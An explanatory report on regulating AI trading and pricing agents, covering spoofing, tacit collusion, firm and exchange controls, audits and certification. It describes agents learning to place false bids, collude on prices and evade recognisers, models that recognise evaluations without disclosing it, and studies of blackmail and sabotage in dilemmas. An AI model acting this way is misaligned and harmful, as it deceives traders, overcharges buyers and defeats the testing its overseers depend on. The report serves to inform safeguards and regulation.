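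Most trading firms couldn't use an agent that never cancels, because it would have to keep its bids open after bad news. Narrower constraints would restrict trading less. A developer could forbid the agent to bid while it is trying to sell, which would block the false bid in the fictional firm's case. A dealer's agent has to quote both prices, so its constraint would need to limit order size instead. An agent with an order to sell 800 shares doesn't need to bid for 5,000. The limit is harder to set for an agent whose only instruction is to make money, because it has no set amount to trade.

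Constraints block a behaviour regardless of why the agent learned it, so they also stop an agent that learned to place large bids because of a coincidence in its training data. But they only block tactics that somebody has thought of in advance. An agent that can't place false bids but can post on social media may learn to mislead traders there. Firms and exchanges can enforce similar limits outside the agent, where further training cannot undo them.

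### Training on the rule book

A rule book covers more than a list of forbidden actions does, because rules against misleading signals also apply to tactics that nobody has tried yet. Hall suggested training agents like Flo, the imaginary agent that profits from instability, to respect such rules. The idea came from a 2022 paper by Anthropic, which trained a neural network to check its own output against a written "constitution" and adjust accordingly. Regulators or exchanges could require an agent's constitution to include their rules.

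Hall's conditions would require firms to update the training whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what the regulator meant, and to keep repeating it so that later learning didn't overwrite it. Firms would also have to test whether the agent values compliance itself or just avoids being caught. An agent that has learned what its recogniser misses would fail that test. The approach also needs a system that can read rules. A Q-learning table can't, so its developer would have to translate them into penalties and constraints.

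The main uncertainty is whether such training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well on the original test and better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although these texts didn't depict situations like those in the test.

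A firm that trains a model on thousands of refusals to spoof may get a model that refuses only those requests. The firm should also explain to the model why a false order harms people, and use examples from outside trading. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. If this holds for trading, the same examples of lawful trading might teach one model not to mislead people and another to avoid whatever compliance officers check for.

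The reward could still undo this work. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues found survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation, as a reward for trading profit alone does. They also found that Claude behaved worse when the story gave the AI another name, so a firm that renames the model as its own trading assistant should test it under the new name.

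In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each failure already had public tests that could measure progress. An equivalent test for market abuse would need a simulated market with traders who can be fooled.

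Anthropic's more recent account is less optimistic. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves lawfully in tests will do so in a crisis the tests left out. This is consistent with the May experiments, which found that some methods carry over much better than others. Hall's question about motives is also getting harder to answer by reading what a model writes, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026).

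### Telling pricing agents to obey competition law

A written instruction is much cheaper than training, but it may have little effect on prices. The small DeepSeek model described earlier charged more after researchers told it to avoid collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues ran a larger test in *Institutional AI* (2026), using fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two agents decided how much of two products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 and ran each version of the test 90 times.

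Without any safeguard, the average rating was 3.10, and half of the runs reached the top level. Adding a written ban on collusion and market division to the prompt lowered the average only to 3.02. GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more with the ban than without it. In a third version, a program watched the market, warned agents that seemed to be dividing it, and fined them between 35% and 100% of a round's profit if they continued. The average fell to 1.82, and only 5.6% of runs reached the top level.

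The fines again rely on the principle that the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the gain from colluding. But the result may overstate the effect on buyers. The program based its fines on the same measures of market division that the researchers used to rate collusion, so agents could improve their rating by dividing the market less visibly. The sellers' total profit fell by only 16%, and fines presumably account for part of the drop.

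*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a smaller experiment, measured prices directly. It used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market from Fish and colleagues, where the competitive price is about $1.47. Agents prompted not to undermine profit charged $1.73 on average. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to $1.58. A penalty that grew with each seller's accumulated overcharge above the competitive price reduced it to $1.51, although the agents did not know the penalty formula and saw only their lower profits. This is an impact penalty with an unusually clear baseline, the competitive price. Garra could calculate that baseline because the demand formula was known, but a real developer would have to estimate it.

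These figures are rough because each version was run only seven times. Agents with the other prompt, which reminds them that a lower price usually sells more, charged $1.40 without any warning or penalty. The reminder lowered prices more than the threat of being watched did, at least for this model, but GPT-4 had kept prices well above the competitive level even with the same reminder.

Telling an agent to obey competition law has another weakness that better models won't fix. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so an agent could follow the law and still overcharge buyers. A developer who wants competitive prices has to instruct the agent to set them, or give it a reward that favors undercutting rivals.

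### Choosing the safeguard by the cause

The right safeguard depends on why the agent causes the harm.

| The harm is | Example | Suitable safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means | False bids that move the price | A reward that removes the gain, or a ban on the action | The agent finds a version nobody recognises |
| A side effect | Selling quickly in a falling market | Limits on order size and speed, or a charge compared with a careful sale | Many agents cause the harm together |
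| Faulty learning | Large bids learned from a coincidence | More varied training data, with a ban on the action until retraining is complete | The new data contains another coincidence |

The wrong safeguard can be useless or make things worse. More varied data would help a spoofing agent estimate more accurately how much false bids earn. A charge for moving prices would cost an honest buyer of 5,000 shares as much as it would cost a spoofer whose bid moved the price by the same amount. A spoofing recogniser would not flag ten agents that sell real shares at the same moment.

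A developer can identify the cause by extending the retraining test described earlier. If a copy of the agent still places large bids after retraining in a simulated market where nobody reacts to them, the developer can then retrain it on different price data as well. If the large bids stop, they came from a coincidence in the original price data. If they continue, they probably benefit the agent in some other way, and any harm to other traders is a side effect.

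## Limits set by firms, exchanges and regulators

A developer may not know what its agent has learned, so others need ways to stop it. Brokers, exchanges and regulators can block an order without knowing why the agent placed it. But each of their controls checks only a few numbers, and an agent can do harm while all of those numbers look normal.

### Checks inside the firm

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. Their systems must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside set limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

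Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets, sets similar duties for firms that trade by algorithm. Their systems must not contribute to a disorderly market or serve any purpose that breaks the rules on market abuse. A technical standard, RTS 6, supplies the details. The table covers the main controls firms use under these rules.

| Control | What it measures | When it acts | What it misses |
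|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | How far an order is from the market price | Before the order leaves | False bids close to the market price |
| Size limit | The number or value of shares in an order | Before the order leaves | False bids no larger than a normal client order |
| Message limit | How many orders and cancellations the firm sends | Before the next message leaves | An agent that deceives people slowly |
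| Loss or position limit | Money lost or shares held so far | When the total reaches the limit | Any tactic that makes money and leaves few shares |
| Kill switch | Nothing, so a person or program has to trigger it | Once triggered, it cancels open orders | Harm already done |
| Abuse surveillance | Patterns in orders and trades | By the start of the next trading day | Genuine sales that together deepen a crash |

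The agent at the fictional trading firm would pass most of these checks. Its false bid is for 5,000 shares at $9.99, one cent below the best bid. The bid is worth about $50,000, an ordinary amount for a firm that trades for pension funds. The agent cancels the bid, so its holdings don't grow. In the earlier example, about one false order in 50 went wrong, and each of those cost $200. A daily loss limit of $10,000 would therefore allow 50 such accidents even if the agent made no money.

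Surveillance has the best chance of catching tacit collusion between separately trained agents, because it can compare what happens to large and small orders over several weeks. Such a pattern can be clear, as it was in Michael Coscia's records, where large orders almost never traded and small ones often did. But RTS 6 requires surveillance for market abuse, and tacit collusion usually isn't market abuse in the legal sense, so a firm could fully comply without ever looking for it.

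A badly designed limit can itself cause harm. For example, a loss limit that makes the agent sell everything it holds can deepen a crash, as stop-loss rules can. A safer limit stops new trades and leaves a person to decide what to do with the existing positions.

RTS 6 also requires a person designated by senior management to approve each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. Investigators can therefore identify who approved an algorithm, and Hall has warned heads of trading that they will have to answer for what their agents do. The rule suits software that changes only when somebody releases a new version. If an agent keeps learning, it changes after every trade without anyone's approval. The firm could treat a change in behaviour as an update, for example by requiring fresh approval if the agent starts cancelling twice as many of its large orders.

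High-frequency firms must keep time-stamped records of all their orders and cancellations. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct what an agent did, but not to find out whether the agent would have placed the same bid if nobody had reacted. The investigator can find that out only if the firm also saves copies of the agent as it learns, along with its reward and, for a language model, its instructions.

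### The failure at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The router was ordinary software, not an AI agent. The SEC described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. The code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, where the marker switched Power Peg back on. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out many smaller ones, but after a change in 2005 it could no longer detect when the customer's order was complete, so it kept sending smaller orders.

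The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%.

The account that received these trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight did not treat such messages as alerts. During the 45 minutes, engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight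 paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

Several simple limits could have caught this failure, because the router was losing money, trading far too much and building up unwanted positions. An agent that learns to deceive other traders does none of these things. Because its results look good, firms are less likely to investigate it than an agent that loses money.

Firms could also set an alarm for unexplained gains. In Byrd's first simulation, the unguided agent that learned to spoof made more than 100 times as much per day as the honest program, a gap that any manager should question. An agent that occasionally gains $10 from false orders would be much harder to notice.

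### Testing an agent before it trades

RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms outside the live market, including at twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Firms must then introduce each algorithm under preset limits on its orders, positions and venues. The tests might well have exposed the fault at Knight, but they are less likely to show whether an agent will learn to mislead people or keep prices high, because that depends on how other traders respond.

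A better test would run the agent for a long time in a simulated market with other learning agents. The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues trained lost most of their excess profit when paired with agents they had not trained with, but regained much of it with further learning. A brief test against an unfamiliar agent would show near-competitive prices, so a regulator might approve an agent that soon learned to collude.

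Goldstein's claim that AI agents can't tell a simulation from a real market holds for Q-learning agents, but not for the latest language models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, and the tests were not trading simulations, but nobody can assume that such a model treats a simulated market as real.

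A model may also identify a test without disclosing that it has done so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results can be misleading. Suppose an agent deceives other traders in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, 1,000 trials will show about four deceptions. The firm would estimate the rate at 0.4%, but the rate would be 10% in a live market that the agent took to be real. Tests could also overstate the rate, since an agent that takes the test for a game may deceive simulated traders because it believes nobody will get hurt.

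Firms can make the simulation harder for the agent to recognise by using real data and the same software connections as in live trading. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during a small live trial. The live trial is more reliable, but real traders bear the losses if something goes wrong, so the firm should keep the agent's orders small and review them daily.

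### Halts, auctions and fees

An exchange sees every firm's orders, so it can react to harm that no single firm would notice. Its best-known tool is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a large price move. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Individual shares also have limits, which for most large companies are 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If trading stays stuck at either limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes.

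In the earlier example, ten agents that all sold after a 1% fall pushed the price down by 6%. A circuit breaker set at 7% would not have stopped them, but one set at 5% would have paused trading after the eighth sale, giving bargain hunters time to arrive before the last two. The pause would not have changed the agents' selling rules, so if no buyers came, the last two sales would still have happened when trading restarted.

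Pauses also stop people from selling when they need to. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first week, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended it. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, which can push the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, finds this effect in a theoretical model. An AI agent could learn by trial and error to sell before a halt, if its developer included halts in its training.

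Circuit breakers respond to price moves of several per cent, so they don't stop spoofing that moves a price by two cents. An exchange can make spoofing harder by changing how orders trade. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second, in which everyone trades at a single price. They wanted to stop fast traders racing to be first by a tiny fraction of a second. Orders would also stay hidden until each auction, so a false bid could not influence anyone beforehand.

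Whether periodic auctions would stop spoofing depends on what the exchange publishes after each one. If it shows unfilled bids, an agent can mislead other traders by leaving a large bid just below the market price and cancelling it before the next auction. If it hides them, the agent cannot mislead anyone this way, but honest traders lose information about supply and demand.

A simpler option is to charge a fee for each canceled order. In the earlier example, a false order earned the agent $10 more than honest trading, so an $11 fee would remove the gain without anyone having to prove deception. But Coscia pointed out at his trial that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. At that rate, a dealer who cancels 49 orders for every one that trades would pay $539 in fees per trade and would probably stop quoting.

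The exchange could also require orders to stay open for a minimum time, which would make it more likely that somebody fills a false one. The false order in the example saved $14 on average and cost $200 when somebody filled it, so the tactic stops being profitable once the chance of a fill rises from the example's 2% to above 7%. Honest dealers would also face more risk, since they could not withdraw a quote when news arrived, and they would probably widen their spreads to compensate.

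### Platforms that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces decide which sellers customers see first. They can use this to make undercutting more profitable, which helps against tacit collusion even when no law has been broken.

Suppose two sellers on a shopping site earn the same amounts as the petrol stations in the earlier example. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price was worth 60 and undercutting was worth 28.

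If the site gives the cheaper seller extra prominence for one day, the seller makes 14 that day instead of 10, then the usual 2 a day. Undercutting is then worth 14 + 9 × 2 = 32, which is still far too little. If the seller keeps its prominent place until a rival beats its price by a wide margin, it makes 7 a day afterwards instead of 2, and undercutting is worth 14 + 9 × 7 = 77. The lasting reward works because it protects the seller from retaliation.

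Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) tested rules of this kind on simulated Q-learning sellers in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. They found that the rules could benefit both buyers and the platform, but that the platform might have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. The rival that loses its place has done nothing unlawful, and buyers who prefer its product may have more trouble finding it. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also prefer high prices, so it may not adopt the rules that are best for buyers.

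### Auditing prices for collusion

A regulator could instead check sellers' records for signs that they aren't competing. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, develop an audit that needs neither the pricing algorithm's code nor evidence of what anyone intended. It measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one:

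1. Group the periods by the price that the seller charged.
2. For each group, find the single alternative price that would have earned the most in those periods.
3. Add up the extra profit from all the groups and divide it by the total number of periods.

When both petrol stations charge the high price, each makes 6 a day. On any one of those days, a station could have made 10 by undercutting, so its regret is 4 a day. The calculation deliberately leaves out the price war that would have followed, because fear of that war keeps the prices high. If both charge the low price and neither could earn more by changing it alone, their regret is zero.

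A weaker measure compares the seller's actual profit only with what it would have made by charging one price throughout. Suppose a shop charges a high price on half of all days and a low price on the rest. A middle price would have earned $4 a day more on the high-price days and $4 a day less on the low-price days, and no other change would have helped. Charging the middle price every day would have earned the same total, so regret is zero by the weaker measure. Calibrated regret is $2 a day on average, because the shop could have switched to the middle price only on its high-price days.

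Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm into charging high prices much of the time. Both sellers profit, and both would pass an audit that used the weaker measure.

The auditor also has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The original proposal, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), solved this by requiring sellers to vary their prices at random, giving every possible price at least a small chance. Many honest sellers would fail that requirement, for example by always charging $2.99 and never $3.00. The newer audit lets sellers avoid some prices, but the auditor assumes those prices would have earned whatever makes the seller's regret highest. The seller passes if its regret is still low.

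Unlike Harrington's proposed ban on algorithms that punish rivals for price cuts, the audit would also catch agents that charge high prices because they never learned that a lower price would earn more. Buyers are worse off in both cases, and the auditor doesn't need to determine which one applies. However, a seller that charges too little could also fail the audit, unless a lower cost would explain its price.

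The audit's main weakness is that a regulator rarely knows exactly what a product costs to supply. The audit passes a seller if any cost in a plausible range would make its prices competitive. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, each unit cost $1.00 and some pairs of agents settled on a price of $1.78. That price would be competitive if each unit cost about $1.35, so an auditor who allowed for costs that high would pass a colluding seller. Hartline and colleagues saw this problem in their own simulations, where Q-learning sellers with high prices failed the audit when the range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, but had low estimated regret when the range extended far above their real costs. They conclude that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which makes the audit slower and easier to dispute.

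The audit also looks at one firm at a time, which is enough for the petrol stations but would not work for crashes. Suppose ten agents sell after a 1% fall. Unless the price soon recovers, each does better by selling than by holding its shares while the other nine sell, so none of them has any regret even though the price falls by 6%.

### Certificates for pricing agents

An audit can find high prices only after buyers have paid them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper in which a small DeepSeek model charged more when told not to collude, argues that firms should have to prove beforehand that their agents compete. An agent that reasons in writing would need a certificate, based on its behaviour in representative situations, before it could make decisions that affect a market.

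According to the paper, the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is difficult and unstable, and nearly impossible to prove, not because it is harmless. If AI agents can collude easily, that reason no longer applies. Enforcement after the event won't solve the problem, because the firm's instructions and the agent's written reasoning may contain no evidence of collusion.

Critics object that agents may collude only in simple simulations. The paper argues that collusion should be easier in real markets because they have stable competitors and predictable demand. Some do, but in experiments by Calvano and colleagues, profits moved closer to the competitive level when there were more sellers or when sellers came and went. Certification therefore seems easier to justify in markets with two or three stable sellers than in all markets.

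The paper also says regulators should assume that firms using uncertified agents intend to collude. The proposal doesn't need this assumption, which would be false for many shops. Governments require safety certificates for lifts without assuming that the owners want to hurt anyone.

Deciding what the certificate should cover is harder. GPT-4 charged much higher prices under one ordinary prompt than under another, so a certificate for the model alone would be little guide to how a shop's agent behaves. Suppose regulators certify three models, each with five common prompts. Testing each of the 15 combinations against itself and all the others takes 120 trials, and updating one model would mean repeating 65 of them. Large suppliers could afford this more easily than small ones, so the rule might leave sellers with fewer kinds of agent to choose from. As with any test, a model may also behave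 differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

### Watching and stopping the whole market

In June, Breeden asked, as a question for research, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals such as financial stability.

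A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would need a way to identify them. EU trading venues must already be able to tell which orders come from algorithms, but that doesn't show whether an algorithm learns or which language model it uses. A regulator that found a fault in one company's model would need a register of the agents built on it to know which ones to stop.

Stopping the agents could also make a crash worse if they are supplying most of the bids. Suppose bids for 10,000 shares are spread evenly within 1% of the current price, and agents placed 8,000 of them. A sale of 2,000 shares normally lowers the price by 0.2%. With the agents switched off, the same sale lowers it by 1%. A switch that blocked only the agents' sales would avoid this problem, but would leave them holding shares they could not sell. Halting all trading is simpler and treats everyone alike, but human traders could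 not sell either.

The Bank of England became more concerned during 2026. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was using simulations to test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 12 November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported a new warning from Hall that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

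The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% let agents act within defined restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy and 2% gave them broad autonomy.

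Human control can't protect a fast market. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise alerts within five seconds. One of Coscia's trading sequences took about two-thirds of a second, so his program could have finished seven before the first alert. Knight's staff were present for the whole 45 minutes. Breeden doubts that a human can realistically approve everything agents do, and has said that finance may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability. In fast trading, people can set limits in advance and decide when to restart an agent. They can approve individual actions only when the actions are few and nothing is lost by waiting.

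### Agents that shop and sell

Shopping is often slow enough for a person to approve each purchase, but many customers will want to avoid that work and will let an agent buy on its own. Payment companies then have to decide how much the agent can spend, how it proves whom it represents, and what happens if it buys the wrong thing.

A spending cap is the simplest control. It needs to cover total spending as well as each purchase, since an agent limited to $200 per purchase can still spend $6,000 in 30 purchases. A cap limits the losses from faulty learning, such as when an agent keeps reordering the same item, but it does not prevent the agent from overpaying below that amount. If a customer allows $120 for running shoes that other shops sell for $95, the agent may pay $120. A seller's agent that deals with many such buyers could learn to find their caps and charge exactly those amounts, so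 a shopping agent should not reveal its cap.

Agents that sell goods need limits on the prices they set. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a book about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one eventually reached $23.7 million. Any sensible maximum price would have stopped this, as an enforced position limit would have stopped Knight's router. But a maximum high enough to allow normal trade would not stop two agents from learning to charge $1.78 for something that should cost $1.47.

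Identity is harder to establish. A bank that receives an order needs to know which agent sent it, which customer the agent acts for and what that customer has authorised. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside companies' automated access to customers' accounts. This keeps out unknown agents but also helps a bank favour its own. Breeden warns of a similar problem in payments, where AI companies and payment systems might each build standards that work only with their own products. Identification can also hurt shoppers, because a shop that recognises an agent's owner can charge that person more.

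For many online payments, EU law requires the customer's approval to be tied to a specific amount and recipient, which is awkward if an agent will choose both later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, instead uses signed digital records called mandates. One can record what the customer asked for and another the actual basket of goods. If the customer asked for a refundable ticket and the agent bought a non-refundable one, the two records make the mistake easy to prove. They are less useful for an instruction like "refresh my wardrobe", one of Breeden's examples, because almost any clothes would satisfy it. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change for agents.

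Some mistakes will get through, so it helps if payments can be reversed. A payment company could hold the money for two days while the customer checks the purchase. For a marketplace with sales of $50 million a day, this would tie up $100 million. At an annual rate of 8%, that costs $8 million a year, or about four cents for every $100 of sales, which is cheap protection against plain errors. Some customers would keep the goods and reverse the payment, so merchants need a way to dispute claims. The Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation for such transactions unresolved.

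Reversing a transaction works less well in financial markets. Someone who buys shares from a faulty agent may resell them within seconds, and cancelling the first trade would then leave the original buyer owing shares they no longer have. Reversal also helps only people who know something went wrong. A shopper would see nothing to dispute if their agent bought the right shoes at a price that two selling agents had learned to keep high.
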